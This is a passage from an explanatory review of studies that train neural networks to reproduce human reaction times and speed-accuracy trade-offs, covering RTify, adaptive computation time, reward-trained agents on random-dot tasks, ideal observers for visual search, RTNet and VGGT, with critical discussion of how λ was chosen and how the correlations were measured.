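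A larger λ makes the network stop earlier, so its average reaction time depends on the λ that the researchers choose. In the theory of reward rate, the waits between trials determine the time cost, but here nothing in the task determines it. The paper describes λ only as a hyperparameter, a setting that researchers choose before training, and gives neither a value nor a method for choosing one. The description that Cheng and colleagues published with their code mentions the penalty but gives no value either. λ can't be compared with the time costs estimated for people because it is defined per step and per unit of logit, not per second.

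How the researchers chose λ matters most when judging the network's overall speed. A match with people's average speed would be impressive if they chose λ without looking at human data. But if they tried several values and kept the one that brought the network closest to people, the match would be no evidence for the claim, even though the training itself used no human reaction times. The paper doesn't make clear which they did.

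Choosing λ could explain much less of the remaining agreement. Like the two parameters researchers tuned in RTNet, λ can't encode which individual pictures are slow. Picking the best value might still inflate the agreement a little.

### Random dots

The human data for the first test came from 21 young adults, who completed about 40,000 trials over four consecutive days. Cochrane, Sims and colleagues (2023) describe the procedure in *Multiple timescales of learning indicated by changes in evidence-accumulation processes*. Each day's session had equal numbers of trials at seven levels of coherence. The lowest was 0.8%, which is close to pure noise, and each level was double the previous one, up to 51.2%. Participants were given the usual instruction to respond as quickly and accurately as possible, and a sound after each answer indicated whether it was right.

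People watched the dots for up to two seconds on a screen that showed 75 frames per second, and the network received 150 frames. Each step therefore corresponds to about 13 milliseconds, so the network's reaction times can be converted directly to milliseconds, unlike those of most networks.

Cheng and colleagues compared the network with people using histograms that recorded speed and accuracy together. They counted a response after 0.8 seconds as 0.8 if it was correct and −0.8 if it was wrong. The share of responses above zero is then the accuracy, and the shape on each side of zero shows how long correct and wrong responses took. They measured the mismatch by averaging the squared differences between the two histograms.

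The network with the time penalty had a smaller mismatch than the uncertainty measure of Goetschalckx and colleagues, and the difference was statistically significant. But that measure, which was designed to follow how reaction times change with the stimulus, is a rather weak baseline, so the result does not show that the penalised network comes close to people. In the May 2024 poster, Cheng and colleagues had already found that a reaction-time function taken from the work of Goetschalckx and colleagues failed to capture the distributions in the random-dot task, even when fitted to human data.

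The paper reports that the network "tends to overfit the modes" of the human distributions. Too many of its reaction times lie near the mode, the most common human reaction time, and too few lie in the tails.

Differences between and within people may explain part of this. The human histograms combine 21 people at different stages of practice. Cochrane and colleagues found that people's drift rates rose steadily over the four days, while their thresholds shifted within and between days. Combining reaction times from fast and slow people, or from hasty and careful sessions, produces a wider spread than any one person shows in a single session. Nothing trains a network with one stopping rule to reproduce this extra spread, even if each person follows a similar rule.

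When Cheng and colleagues trained the same stopping module on the human histograms, with the network still frozen, it reproduced the full distribution at all seven levels. The architecture can therefore produce the human spread of reaction times, but the time penalty doesn't make it do so. This limits the claim that reaction times follow from the speed-accuracy trade-off, because theories of decision-making differ most in their predictions about the tails. The paper also gives no separate figures showing whether the penalised network's errors were slower or faster than its correct responses.

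The absolute reaction times raise another difficulty. Ratcliff and McKoon's estimates of human non-decision time would correspond to 31 to 35 frames. The network presses no key, and Cheng and colleagues describe no allowance for this time, so a network that shared only the human decision process should respond about 30 frames earlier than people do. If its reaction times peak where human ones do, its decision process must take longer than theirs, and a weak time penalty (a low λ) could cause this. The penalty's strength may therefore have unintentionally replaced the usual constant for non-decision time.

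The penalised network also came close to human accuracy at all seven levels, although nobody trained it to make human errors. Without the stopping module, the frozen network matched human accuracy less well. In a separate experiment, Cheng and colleagues fitted the module only to the times of people's correct responses, and the network again came close to human accuracy. Human-like accuracy seems to come with human-like speed in this network, so the accuracy match adds less evidence than an independent result would.

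The result shows that the frozen network gets about as much information from the dots in a given time as people do in a full reaction time of the same length. If people spend only part of that time weighing evidence, they gather information more efficiently than the network does.

### Pictures of objects

Ordinary still pictures provide a different kind of test because they supply no new evidence after they appear. Extra time can help only if the network or the brain keeps processing the same picture. The human data came from *Evidence that recurrent circuits are critical to the ventral stream's execution* (Kar, Kubilius and colleagues, 2019), which studied pictures that are hard for ordinary image-recognition networks. For many of these pictures, the brain activity that identified the object emerged only 150 to 200 milliseconds after the picture appeared. Kar and colleagues concluded that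 recurrent processing, in which later stages of vision feed back into the computation, is critical for recognising objects.

This gives some reason to expect that a recurrent network would need more steps for the pictures that slow people down. Eighty-eight people took part online. The 1,320 pictures showed objects from ten categories, with 20 photographs and 112 computer-generated images per category. The generated images showed the objects in various positions on different backgrounds.

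Cheng and colleagues used CORnet-S, a network whose layers imitate the stages of the primate visual system. The original runs its last visual stage for only two steps, which would allow only two reaction times, so they extended it to 20. After training, the network classified 75.2% of new pictures correctly. They then froze it and trained the stopping module as before.

Only the average human reaction time for each picture was available, so the researchers could compare averages but not distributions:

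| Model | Human reaction times used in training? | Correlation with human times |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping module fitted to people | Yes | 0.51 |
| Stopping module with time penalty | No | 0.40 |
| Uncertainty measure | No | 0.36 |

To judge whether the small gap between the last two rows could be due to chance, the researchers drew many random samples from the data, with repeats, and recalculated both correlations each time (a method called bootstrapping). The time penalty did better in 87.1% of samples. Researchers usually want at least 95% before they call a difference reliable, so the data do not firmly establish that the penalty predicts human times better than uncertainty does. By comparison, in 99.9% of samples the fitted module did better than a method that stops once the network's outputs are certain enough.

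Cheng and colleagues put more weight on another comparison, in which they left out the pictures on which the model was most uncertain. The correlation between uncertainty and human times then fell from 0.36 to 0.05, which is indistinguishable from zero. The correlation between the penalised network's stopping times and human times stayed at 0.41 when they left out the pictures on which that network was slowest. Uncertainty seems to identify a group of difficult pictures without predicting human times on the rest, whereas the stopping times also help predict those.

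This is better evidence for the penalised network than the difference between 0.40 and 0.36. Leaving out extreme cases normally lowers a correlation, so it is reassuring that the 0.40 did not depend on them. But the researchers excluded a different set of pictures for each model, and the result for uncertainty may depend on the cutoff they chose.

The people and the network also did different tasks. On each trial, people chose between two objects, while the network chose among ten categories. The researchers could not match the tasks because the data did not include which two objects were offered on each trial. A picture of a dog might take longer to classify when the other option is a bear than when it is a car. Averaging over many pairs removes some of this variation, but the average still reflects how hard it is to tell the dog from one other object at a time, while the network had to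 rule out nine at once. If the extra options slowed the network equally on every picture, the correlation would not change, but a picture that resembles several categories could slow the network far more than it slows people. The mismatch probably lowers the correlation, which would make 0.40 an underestimate of how well the time penalty can reproduce human reaction times.

The penalised version explained about 60% as much of the variation in human reaction times as the fitted version did, without using any of those times. The real gap might be smaller, because the paper doesn't report whether the fitted module's correlation was measured on pictures it had not been trained on.

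Even the fitted module left most of the variation unexplained, and another part of the study suggests that the cause lies outside the module. Cheng and colleagues took VGG-19, an image-recognition network with no recurrent steps, and added a module in which groups of simulated neurons compete until one reaches a threshold. Fitted to human times, this module gave a correlation of 0.49, close to the earlier 0.51, although the vision network and the stopping mechanism were both different. Noise in the human averages, the difference between the two tasks, or weaknesses that the vision networks share could all limit the correlation. The paper does not report how consistent the human averages are, so it is unclear how close 0.51 is to the highest correlation any model could reach.

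About 85% of the pictures were computer-generated and the data sets were small, both of which Cheng and colleagues named as limitations. They called for larger collections of natural images with reaction times. *Growing a Neural Network in Breadth, Depth, and Time* has since made the comparison with a much larger set of human responses to photographs.

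## Do other ways of charging a network for time give the same result?

Networks also take longer over harder stimuli when researchers penalize time in simpler ways than Cheng and colleagues did, so this part of the human pattern doesn't depend on a penalty that grows with confidence. There is less evidence of a closer match. One team compared its networks with people picture by picture and found a correlation of about 0.30, while most of the others looked only for general similarities.

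### Networks that learn when to stop

Engineers taught networks to choose their own number of steps several years before *RTify* appeared. In 2016, designers normally fixed a recurrent network's number of steps in advance. *Adaptive Computation Time for Recurrent Neural Networks* (Graves, 2016) added a halting unit, an extra output that gives a number between 0 and 1 at each step. The network adds up these numbers and stops when the total reaches 0.99. Its answer is a weighted average of its outputs at all the steps so far. Each output's weight is the halting unit's number for that step, except the last weight, which is whatever brings the total to 1. If the halting unit gives 0.2, 0.5 and 0.6, the network stops at the third step, and the three outputs get weights of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3.

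Without a penalty on time, such a network tends to run for as long as it can, so Graves added one for the number of steps plus the last weight. The number of steps changes in jumps, which gradient descent cannot handle, so Graves ignored the jumps and let training adjust only the last weight.

In one test, the network had to work out whether a row of up to 64 digits contained an odd number of ones. Networks without the halting unit got almost 40% wrong, where guessing would get 50% wrong. With a small enough time penalty, networks that could take extra steps got fewer than 5% wrong. Graves compared their trade-off to that of a person deciding under time pressure, but did not test people. He warned that researchers had to choose the weight of the time penalty by hand, and that the network's behaviour was "quite sensitive" to it. The same problem makes the overall speed of the network in *RTify*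 hard to interpret.

PonderNet, which Banino, Balaguer and Blundell introduced in 2021, also spreads its answer over possible stopping steps and penalises computation. *Adaptive recurrent vision performs zero-shot computation scaling to unseen difficulty levels* (2023) applied Graves's method to recurrent networks for vision. Both were engineering projects meant to save computation rather than to explain human behaviour.

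### Charging for the expected step

In *Growing a Neural Network in Breadth, Depth, and Time*, Butkus, Gupta and Kriegeskorte applied a similar idea to human reaction times in May 2026. Their recurrent network processes a small photograph for five steps. At each step, it gives a probability for each of ten labels, such as "deer" or "automobile". A small additional network turns the activity at each step into a weight, and the final answer is the weighted average of the five sets of probabilities. The time cost is the expected step under these weights, divided by four:

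time cost = (*w*₁ × 1 + *w*₂ × 2 + *w*₃ × 3 + *w*₄ × 4 + *w*₅ × 5) / 4

The training loss is an error term plus λ times this time penalty. The error term is 0 for a perfect network and 1 for one that guesses. If λ is 0.2, moving the expected step from 3 to 4 adds 0.05 to the loss through the time penalty, so the move lowers the total loss only if it reduces the error term by more than 0.05.

An extra step adds the same amount to the loss whether the network is confident or not. In *RTify*, the penalty was smaller on hard pictures, which encouraged the network to take longer over them. Here, the only reason to rely on later steps is that they improve the answer.

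Penalizing a network for its expected step can fail to stop it from relying on late steps. When Graves tried it, networks kept the expected step low by giving the first step most of the weight, but they produced such large values at the last step that those values still dominated the average. This doesn't work in the network built by Butkus and colleagues, because it averages probabilities, which cannot exceed 1. A step with a weight of 0.1 can therefore add at most 0.1 to the probability of any label.

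The researchers trained ten networks at each of ten values of λ, from 0.1 to 1, and averaged the results of all 100 before comparing them with people. They therefore did not pick the value of λ that best matched human reaction times. The description of *RTify* does not rule out that its λ was picked this way.

The human data consisted of about 50 judgements of each of 10,000 photographs. Across these photographs, the networks' average time had a rank correlation of 0.299 with the median human reaction time. Rank correlation here measures how similarly the networks and people order the pictures from fast to slow. Both were fastest on automobiles and slowest on deer, but only people recognised horses quickly.

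The correlation fell only slightly, to 0.258, when the researchers held constant how much people disagreed about each picture's label. They checked this because ambiguous pictures slow everyone down, which alone could have produced the correlation. Among the 3,565 pictures that everyone labelled the same way, the correlation was still 0.213.

However, disagreement is a rough measure of difficulty. Everyone may recognise a bird in an odd pose, but only after a longer look. The remaining correlation may therefore still reflect difficulty that doesn't lead to disagreement. This would not count against the theory, which predicts that people and networks should both spend longer on difficult pictures when the extra time helps.

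The correlation is weaker than the 0.40 in *RTify*, but the two studies used different pictures and human tasks. People spent about a second finding and clicking a label, and any variation in that time unrelated to the picture would have lowered the correlation. Leaving out the slowest 2% of pictures made little difference. Among the 60% of pictures with median times below 1.5 seconds, the correlation fell to 0.15, partly because these times varied less.

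The network also runs all five steps on every picture, and its "time" measures how much its answer relies on the later steps. Pictures with times of 2.5 and 3 steps therefore take equally long to process. The result shows that later processing is more useful on pictures that slow people down, but not that the network takes longer on them.

In another test, the researchers covered part of each picture with a grey square, which none of the training pictures had. As the covered area rose from nothing to 20% of the picture, average time rose from 2.73 to 2.87 steps. This increase is in the expected direction, but it is only about 5%, and it did not prevent accuracy from falling from 87% to 68%.

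Butkus and colleagues also penalised the number of layers in the network and the number of channels, or filters, in each layer. With no penalty on size, raising λ from 0 to 1 reduced accuracy only from 88% to 85%. With a very large size penalty, the same change reduced it from 54% to 38%. Small networks need the extra steps more because they can do less in each one.

Among networks that were at least 70% accurate, 32 could not have used less of one resource without using more of another. Their average times ranged from 1.1 to 4.9 steps, almost the whole possible range. The penalty on time therefore doesn't determine the best speed on its own. Two decision-makers, such as a person and a network, may differ in speed under the same time penalty because one has more computing resources.

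### Making later rewards worth less

Researchers can also train a network by reinforcement learning, in which the network, usually called an agent, tries out actions and learns which ones bring the most reward. Most of these methods discount future rewards, counting a reward that is *n* steps away as γⁿ times its value. The discount factor γ is slightly below 1, and a lower value gives later rewards less weight relative to immediate ones.

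Discounting penalizes waiting because each extra step shrinks the agent's expected reward. If γ is 0.99 and a correct answer earns one point, an agent that is certain of the answer loses about 0.01 points by waiting one more step, and an agent that is 50% sure loses about 0.005. Discounting therefore also penalizes waiting more when the agent is confident, but in a two-choice task, at most twice as much as when it is guessing. The penalty in *RTify* has no such limit and can even become negative.

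The choice of γ has a large effect on speed. In a diffusion model with a drift rate and noise of 1 and steps of a sixtieth of a second, the best threshold for a γ of 0.99 is 0.55, which gives 75% correct answers and a mean decision time of 0.28 seconds. Raising γ to 0.999 raises the best threshold to 1.68, accuracy to 97% and the mean decision time to about 1.6 seconds. By choosing γ freely, a researcher can therefore produce almost any speed, just as with λ.

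*Primate-like perceptual decision making emerges through deep recurrent reinforcement learning* (Wispinski, Stone and colleagues, 2026) trained agents this way on the random-dot task. The agents received the raw pixels of a 60-frame-per-second video and at each step could answer "left", answer "right" or wait. A correct answer earned one point and a wrong answer earned nothing. (The paper gives the reward for answering before or after the dots appeared as −0.1 in one place and +0.1 in another.) Training mixed seven levels of coherence, from 0% to 100%, and used no human or animal data.

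The trained agents were slower and less accurate when coherence was low. Across groups of 15 agents with different discount factors (γ), agents with a higher γ took longer and made fewer errors, so this setting controlled the speed-accuracy trade-off.

The standard discount factor was 0.99, at which a reward loses about 45% of its value in one second. That is far too steep to be a realistic human preference, so the discount factor in these agents is better understood as representing a general penalty for taking time.

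The researchers found signs of evidence accumulation inside the agents. Some units responded to the motion at each moment, while the activity of others built up over time, faster when the motion was stronger. The activity just before a response was most consistent with a falling threshold. According to the theory, the threshold should fall when some trials contain no information, as those at 0% coherence did. The agents in this analysis also had only two seconds to answer, which is another reason to lower the threshold.

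The researchers also trained a simple classifier to predict an agent's eventual answer from its internal activity. On some trials, the prediction switched from one side to the other before the agent responded, as if the agent had changed its mind. These switches were more common when the motion was weak, and they corrected errors more often than they introduced them. Other researchers had found the same two patterns in recordings from monkeys' brains.

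### When the behaviour matches but the mechanism doesn't

Wispinski and colleagues then removed the recurrent layer from some of the agents, so they could carry information between steps only through the last few video frames. These agents learned the task faster than the originals, and their accuracy and reaction times varied with coherence in a similar way. But their activity jumped at the last step before a response instead of building up gradually, which suggests they were waiting for a single burst of unusually clear motion.

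This strategy is slower on hard trials because clear bursts are less common when the motion is weak. It is also fairly accurate because a very clear burst rarely points the wrong way. An agent can therefore reproduce the most familiar features of human decisions without accumulating evidence.

The result also weakens one of the paper's arguments that the original agents combined several steps. Their average accuracy was 93%, whereas a hand-built model that measured the motion got only 80% correct from a single step. But the agents without recurrence also beat 80%, apparently while deciding on single samples. They could do so because they chose which sample to act on, while the hand-built model had to use the first one. The original agents' internal activity is much better evidence of accumulation than their accuracy is.

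Noise in training mattered too. Agents trained only on dots that all moved together did no better than the single-step model when later tested on noisy dots. The first few frames had always been enough to get the answer in training, so these agents had no incentive to learn to wait.

To compare agents with people, the researchers trained ten more agents to control a simulated arm and reach towards one of two targets. Thirteen students did a similar task with their own arms. Both groups were slower and less accurate on hard trials, and their hands followed more curved paths. Both also changed direction mid-reach more often when the motion was weak. These changes of direction usually corrected errors, although the evidence for this was much stronger in the people than in the agents.

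The students rated their confidence after each decision. The agents could not do this, but part of each network estimates how much reward to expect. This estimate varied with coherence much as the students' confidence did.

These are similarities in the direction of each effect. The researchers did not test how well the agents predicted the students' reaction times, and the agents were noticeably faster and less variable than the students. The researchers attribute this to the agents' simulated nerves and muscles having no delays or noise. Adding a constant delay would bring the average times closer together but would not make the agents' times more variable. The reaction times of the penalised network in *RTify* also varied too little.

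The arm agents also received a small reward at each step for moving their hand forward, which made the task easier to learn. So discounting was not the only influence on when they moved.

### Other agents trained by reward

Song, Yang and Wang (2017) used rewards to train recurrent networks, giving them noisy numbers as evidence rather than pictures. In *Emergent mechanisms of evidence integration in recurrent neural networks* (2018), Quax and van Gerven trained a network to tell apart two handwritten digits hidden in noise. At each step, the network could name a digit or take another look, up to 50 looks. Discounting later rewards made it answer once further looks stopped being useful.

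The network took more looks at noisier digits, and the number of looks varied more for those digits. When Quax and van Gerven trained a network only on digits with no noise or 75% noise, it still took a sensible number of looks at noise levels in between. It had apparently learned to estimate the quality of the evidence, not just a separate delay for each noise level.

They also found that extra looks improved accuracy only if the noise changed from one look to the next. The network built by Butkus and colleagues did gain accuracy from later steps on an unchanging picture, perhaps because it has several layers that can refine one another's output. A time cost therefore makes a network slower on hard, unchanging pictures only if its design lets it use the extra time to improve accuracy.

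Quax and van Gerven's network was faster when it was wrong than when it was right, which is harder to explain. They point out that people show the same pattern under time pressure, and suggest that the limit on looks had a similar effect on the network. But the best response to a deadline is a falling threshold, which makes errors slower than correct answers, so the network's fast errors probably don't come from an optimal balance of time and accuracy. The network may not have learned the best policy, and the researchers note that its performance varied between training runs.

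Agents trained with reward can do well on timed tasks without developing human-like timing. *Chronocooked* (2026) tested agents on tasks that required a sense of how much time had passed, such as producing an interval of a certain length. Most of the agents solved the tasks, but none showed the characteristic features of human timing. This doesn't contradict the other results, because judging an interval is different from deciding when to stop looking.

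### Deducting points for each step

Grahek, Karkada Ashok and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement-Based Control of Information Processing in Recurrent Neural Networks*, penalised each step directly. They trained a two-neuron recurrent network to judge whether a stream of noisy numbers favoured "left" or "right". They then froze this network and trained a separate controller to choose at each step whether to continue or answer. A correct answer earned one point and a wrong one lost five. Each further step also lost points, and the penalty per step rose as the trial went on.

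The researchers trained ten controllers with basic charges per step ranging from 0.0004 to 0.004 points. For each charge, they calculated how many steps would earn the most if the network added up its evidence perfectly. The controllers' average number of steps closely matched these values. Higher charges led to fewer steps and lower accuracy.

This supports a part of the theory that *RTify* doesn't test. Cheng and colleagues never calculated the best stopping times for their network, so it isn't clear how close training brought the network to them. Grahek and colleagues had a standard for comparison and showed that learning by trial and error can get close to it.

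The number of steps varied more from trial to trial when several choices earned almost the same reward. Similarly, Drugowitsch and colleagues found that their participants' thresholds were furthest from the best ones where this reduced reward the least. In both cases, learning has little to correct when mistakes barely reduce reward.

The study doesn't show that the controller's timing is human-like, because the researchers didn't compare it with human data. They also trained each controller at a single level of difficulty, so it couldn't learn to spend longer on harder trials. They named whether controllers learn to do this as the next thing to test.

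### Calculating the best times for visual search

Some researchers have skipped training and calculated how an ideal observer would balance time against errors. Bo Chen and Pietro Perona did this for visual search, in which a person looks for a target among similar objects. An early version of their model appeared in *Predicting response time and error rates in visual search* (Chen, Navalpakkam and Perona, 2011). In their experiments, the objects are tilted bars, and at most one has the target's angle. The viewer keeps looking at the centre of the screen and reports whether the target is there.

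The observer gathers evidence at every location at once. Let *Z* be the evidence for a target at one location, measured as a log-likelihood ratio. Since the target can be in only one of the *M* locations, the observer averages the likelihood ratios:

*S* = log [ (e^*Z*₁ + e^*Z*₂ + … + e^*Z*ₘ) / *M* ]

Suppose *Z* is 3 at one location and −1 at all the others. With three bars on the screen, the odds that a target is present are about 7 to 1. With 12 bars, they are only about 2 to 1, because there are more places where noise could have produced the same signal as a target. The observer therefore has to look longer when there are more bars.

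In *Towards an optimal decision strategy of visual search*, Chen and Perona (2014) define the best stopping rule as the one that minimises Bayes risk, as in the theory of two-way choices. Dynamic programming can find this rule when there are only a few locations. With more, the calculation becomes impractical because the observer has to track the evidence at each location separately. The same total *S* can come from one promising location or from several doubtful ones, which call for different amounts of further looking.

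For comparisons with people, Chen (2016, *Quantum of Vision*) therefore used a simpler rule that stops when *S* reaches a fixed upper or lower threshold. This rule is close to optimal when errors are very rare, but not exactly optimal otherwise.

Before fitting the model to any human data, Chen simulated it with plausible settings for the neurons that supply its evidence. The model reproduced several well-known findings about human search. When the target was hard to tell apart from the other bars, response times rose linearly with the number of bars, and about twice as steeply when there was no target. When the target stood out, the number of bars made almost no difference. The distribution of response times also had the long right tail typical of people.

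The optimal model and a simpler competitor make different predictions when the number of bars changes unpredictably between trials. The optimal observer estimates how crowded each display is while it searches, so it takes longer over crowded displays and makes about the same share of errors on all of them. The simpler observer assumes average crowding every time, so it takes about equally long to find a target but makes many more errors on some displays than on others. In data that Wolfe, Palmer and Horowitz had collected earlier, people behaved like the optimal observer. This is stronger evidence for the model than a good fit, because the prediction could easily have failed.

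Chen then fitted the model to nine people, who searched displays of 3, 6 or 12 bars at three levels of difficulty. The model had two thresholds for each of the nine combinations, plus one setting for the quality of a person's vision and two for non-decision time. Chen estimated these last three settings from trials in separate blocks, then used them to predict each person's results when the displays were mixed, adjusting only the thresholds. The predictions were good, which suggests the settings describe something real about each person.

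However, fitting thresholds to people's data cannot show that people set them optimally. Chen therefore also required each person's thresholds to minimise a single Bayes risk, with the same penalties for errors in every block. This cut the number of adjustable settings from 21 to 5, and for some people the fit became markedly worse. Chen interprets this to mean that these people weighed errors differently from block to block. If so, a constant balance between time and errors did not explain their behaviour. Chen and Perona (2015), in *Speed versus accuracy in visual search*, emphasise the successful predictions and also show that a network of simulated spiking neurons could closely approximate the model.

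Even a perfect fit would not show whether people search optimally. Chen notes that this depends on how good the signals from the eye are, which nobody had measured in these participants. If the participants' signals were better than the model assumes, an optimal observer would have been faster or more accurate than they were.

In *Optimal visual search with highly heuristic decision rules*, Zhang and Geisler (2025) studied searches of very brief displays and found that simple, fixed rules came close to the best possible accuracy. A person who performs almost optimally may therefore be using a shortcut. *Human visual search follows a suboptimal Bayesian strategy* reports that when people can move their eyes, their eye movements fit a limited strategy better than the ideal one. The best-fitting model had a limited memory and could not make long or perfectly accurate eye movements.

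### Results by type of time cost

The table includes Chen and Perona's observer for comparison, although it is the only model here whose thresholds the researchers fitted to people.

| Study | Objective | Task | What the researchers compared with people | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Butkus and colleagues | Few errors, with a charge for the expected step | Labelling small photographs | Time for each of 10,000 pictures | Correlation of 0.30, or 0.26 with disagreement held constant |
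| Wispinski and colleagues | Rewards that lose value with time | Random dots | General patterns in 13 students | Similar effects of difficulty, but agents faster and less variable |
| Quax and van Gerven | Rewards that lose value with time | Noisy handwritten digits | Patterns in earlier publications | More looks at noisier digits; fast errors |
| Grahek and colleagues | Points for answers, minus a charge for each step | Noisy left-or-right evidence | Nothing | Close to the number of steps that earns the most |
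| Chen and Perona | Few errors, with a charge for time | Visual search | Response times and errors of nine people | Good fit with flexible thresholds; worse for some people with constant penalties |

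## Does the match need a price on time at all?

A network can be slow on the same decisions as people even if nobody penalised it for taking time. Most networks of this kind stop once they are confident enough, and some never stop early. So if people and a network are slow on the same decisions, that doesn't show that a penalty for taking time caused the match.

A model may still need a penalty for taking time to explain how fast people are overall, when they give up on a hopeless decision, and how much they speed up when time becomes more valuable. Few studies of networks have compared them with people on any of these.

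### Stopping when confident

Entropy measures how uncertain a set of probabilities is:

*H* = −(*p*₁ log₂ *p*₁ + *p*₂ log₂ *p*₂ + … + *p*ₙ log₂ *p*ₙ)

With two possible answers, the entropy is 1 bit when each has a probability of 50%, 0.47 bits at 90% and 10%, and 0.08 bits at 99% and 1%. A network that gives probabilities at every step can therefore stop when their entropy falls below a threshold.

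Spoerer, Kietzmann and colleagues (2020), in *Recurrent neural networks can explain flexible trading of speed and accuracy*, applied this rule to a recurrent network that runs for up to eight steps. Lowering the entropy threshold made the network slower and more accurate, and at any given threshold it spent longer on harder pictures.

The study compared the network with 20 people who judged whether each of 96 pictures showed something animate. It used the entropy threshold that gave the highest correlation with human reaction times, and tested that threshold on a picture and a person left out when choosing it. So the model used human reaction times, but only to set this one number.

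The recurrent network predicted people's reaction times better than any of the feedforward networks tested, which pass information in one direction only. One of these ran the same sequence of computations but used separate weights for each step, so it had seven times as many parameters as the recurrent network. However, no feedforward network did significantly better than a recurrent network with random internal weights. Only the final readout and entropy threshold of that random network had been adjusted to the task and the human data, so some of the agreement with people's times probably comes from the recurrent design rather than from anything the trained network learned about objects.

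Training also rewarded the network for getting the answer early. Spoerer and colleagues averaged its error over all eight steps, so a wrong answer at the first step counted as much as one at the last. This didn't penalise the network for continuing, though.

### How a confidence threshold resembles a time cost

With two possible answers, stopping at a fixed entropy is the same as stopping at a fixed probability of being right. An entropy of 0.47 bits means 90% confidence, or a log-likelihood ratio of about 2.2 if both answers were equally likely at the start. If the network weighs its evidence correctly, this stopping rule is Wald's test, and every threshold in Wald's test is the best one for some time penalty. A researcher who picks a confidence threshold has therefore implicitly picked a time penalty.

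That choice has a large effect on average speed but much less on which items are slow. In the simple diffusion model, with noise of 1, the mean decision times for three stimuli are:

| Drift rate | Threshold of 0.55 | Threshold of 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 (easy) | 0.22 s | 0.54 s |
| 1 | 0.28 s | 0.88 s |
| 0.5 (hard) | 0.30 s | 1.10 s |

Doubling the threshold makes these decisions 2.4 to 3.7 times as long but doesn't change their order. The formula gives the same order at any threshold, as long as all the stimuli share one. If every picture had its own drift rate, a model of this kind would rank the pictures identically at every λ. A rank correlation with human times could then show that the model had the right drift rates, but it would give no information about λ, the penalty on time.

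Goetschalckx and colleagues used no stopping rule. Their measure adds up a network's uncertainty over its steps, using subjective logic, a theory of reasoning with uncertain evidence. A network whose uncertainty falls early gets a low total, which represents a fast response. The measure followed human patterns on tasks as different as grouping parts of a picture, mentally simulating events and categorising scenes.

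### Averaging out a network's own noise

RTNet, the digit-recognition network built by Rafiei and colleagues, takes longer on ambiguous digits for a different reason. Each of its weights has a range of plausible values, learned in training, instead of one fixed value. At every step, RTNet draws a new value for each weight, processes the same picture again and gets a slightly different result. It adds up the evidence for each possible answer and stops when one total reaches a threshold. A clear "3" produces much the same result each time, so the total for "3" rises quickly. When a digit is ambiguous, the evidence is split between several answers, so each total rises more slowly.

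The 60 people in the study identified noisy digits from 1 to 8. The digits varied in difficulty, and the instructions stressed either speed or accuracy. According to Georgia Tech's *A New Neural Network Makes Decisions Like a Human Would*, the team trained RTNet on clean digits and added noise only when testing it. The researchers set the noise level to match people's overall accuracy, and set separate thresholds to match people's accuracy under each instruction. They didn't fit anything to reaction times.

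RTNet reproduced several of the harder regularities. Like people's, its reaction times were skewed to the right, and more so for easy digits and under the accuracy instruction. Its errors were slower than its correct responses. It also sometimes changed its answer when shown a digit again, though for 20% of the images, compared with 36% for people.

The researchers judged the image-by-image predictions against a noise ceiling, the highest correlation a model could be expected to reach given how much people differ. They estimated it by correlating each person's reaction times with the average of everyone else's. RTNet's correlation with individual people was 79.6% of this ceiling. Spoerer and colleagues' recurrent network reached 64.4%, and two networks that can answer before they finish processing, MSDNet and CNet, reached 50% and 20.3%.

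These percentages pool all four conditions, which makes them look better than they would in a test on similar images. People were slower on noisier digits and when told to be accurate, and a model can raise its correlation considerably by predicting only those differences. The separate thresholds helped RTNet predict the effect of the instructions. But within every condition, its predictions were still better than chance and better than those of the other three networks.

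RTNet matched people best on these digits without being trained to balance time against accuracy, and its designers describe its stopping rule as non-optimal. If the threshold is 10, RTNet stops when the two leading totals are 10 and 9.5 just as it would at 10 and 2, although its answer in the first case is close to a guess. An ideal observer would balance time and accuracy better by also considering the lead over the other answers.

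### Hick's law from an entropy threshold

Johnson, Krouglova and colleagues (2025), in *Inferring response times of perceptual decisions with Poisson variational autoencoders*, built a model that identifies digits from simulated nerve impulses, or spikes. Its encoder turns a picture of a digit into firing rates for 128 simulated neurons, which then fire at random at those rates. Its decoder counts the spikes so far and gives a probability for each digit. The model answers when the entropy of these probabilities falls below a fixed threshold.

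The researchers trained the encoder to use few spikes while keeping enough information to reconstruct the picture. This resembles a penalty on energy use rather than on time. If anything, the penalty should make the model slower, because fewer spikes carry less evidence per second. They trained the decoder to name the digit, and used no human data to train either part.

Repeated trials with the same picture gave different answers and different reaction times. The distribution of reaction times had a long right tail for an easy digit, and was broader and more symmetrical for a digit that looked like both a 4 and a 7. Lowering the entropy threshold made the model slower and more accurate. When the researchers trained the decoder on different numbers of digits, mean reaction time rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of options, as in Hick's law.

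The stopping rule explains much of this last result. With *n* equally likely options, the entropy starts at log₂ *n* bits. If spikes supply *r* bits per second and the model stops at *H*₀ bits, then

decision time = (log₂ *n* − *H*₀) / *r*

Suppose *r* is 5 and *H*₀ is 0.5. The decision takes 0.1 seconds with two options, 0.3 with four and 0.5 with eight, so each doubling adds 0.2 seconds. Real evidence doesn't arrive at such a steady rate, but the logarithm in Hick's law is already in the definition of entropy. The law is therefore a weaker test of a model with an entropy threshold than of a network trained only on errors and time.

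Johnson and colleagues measured the model's response times in arbitrary units and compared its curves with published human ones. The study therefore shows that the general patterns don't require a time penalty, but it doesn't show how closely the model matches people on particular digits.

### Where the answer settles inside a network

Some matches involve no stopping rule. Bonnen, Malik and Kanazawa (2026), in *Human-level 3D shape perception emerges from multi-view learning*, tested VGGT, a network that had learned to work out depth and camera positions from photographs of the same scene. On each trial, people saw three pictures, two of which showed the same object from different angles, and picked the odd one out. More than 300 people completed about 25,000 trials.

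VGGT matched people's accuracy without any training on the task. It runs all 24 of its layers on every trial, so the researchers looked for the earliest layer at which the correct answer appeared and then stayed through the last layer. People responded more slowly when this "solution layer" came later, by about 31 milliseconds per layer, with a correlation of 0.80.

The network could not use the solution layer to decide when to stop. At layer 12, for example, it cannot determine whether its answer is correct or whether layer 15 will change it. The solution layer is only an outside observer's measure of how much processing a trial needed.

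Bonnen and colleagues also report that the relationship remained when they controlled for the network's confidence, but that correlation was only 0.159. They accept that people and the network may find the same trials difficult without solving them in the same way. People look back and forth between the pictures over three or four seconds, which VGGT cannot do.

### Why 0.80 is not better than 0.40

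The correlation of 0.80 looks twice as strong as the 0.40 that Cheng and colleagues found, but the two numbers measure different things. Bonnen and colleagues grouped their trials by solution layer and averaged the human times in each group, which left 19 data points. Averaging removes most of the variation that the model fails to predict. If each group contains *m* observations and the relationship is roughly linear, a correlation of *r* between individual observations becomes about

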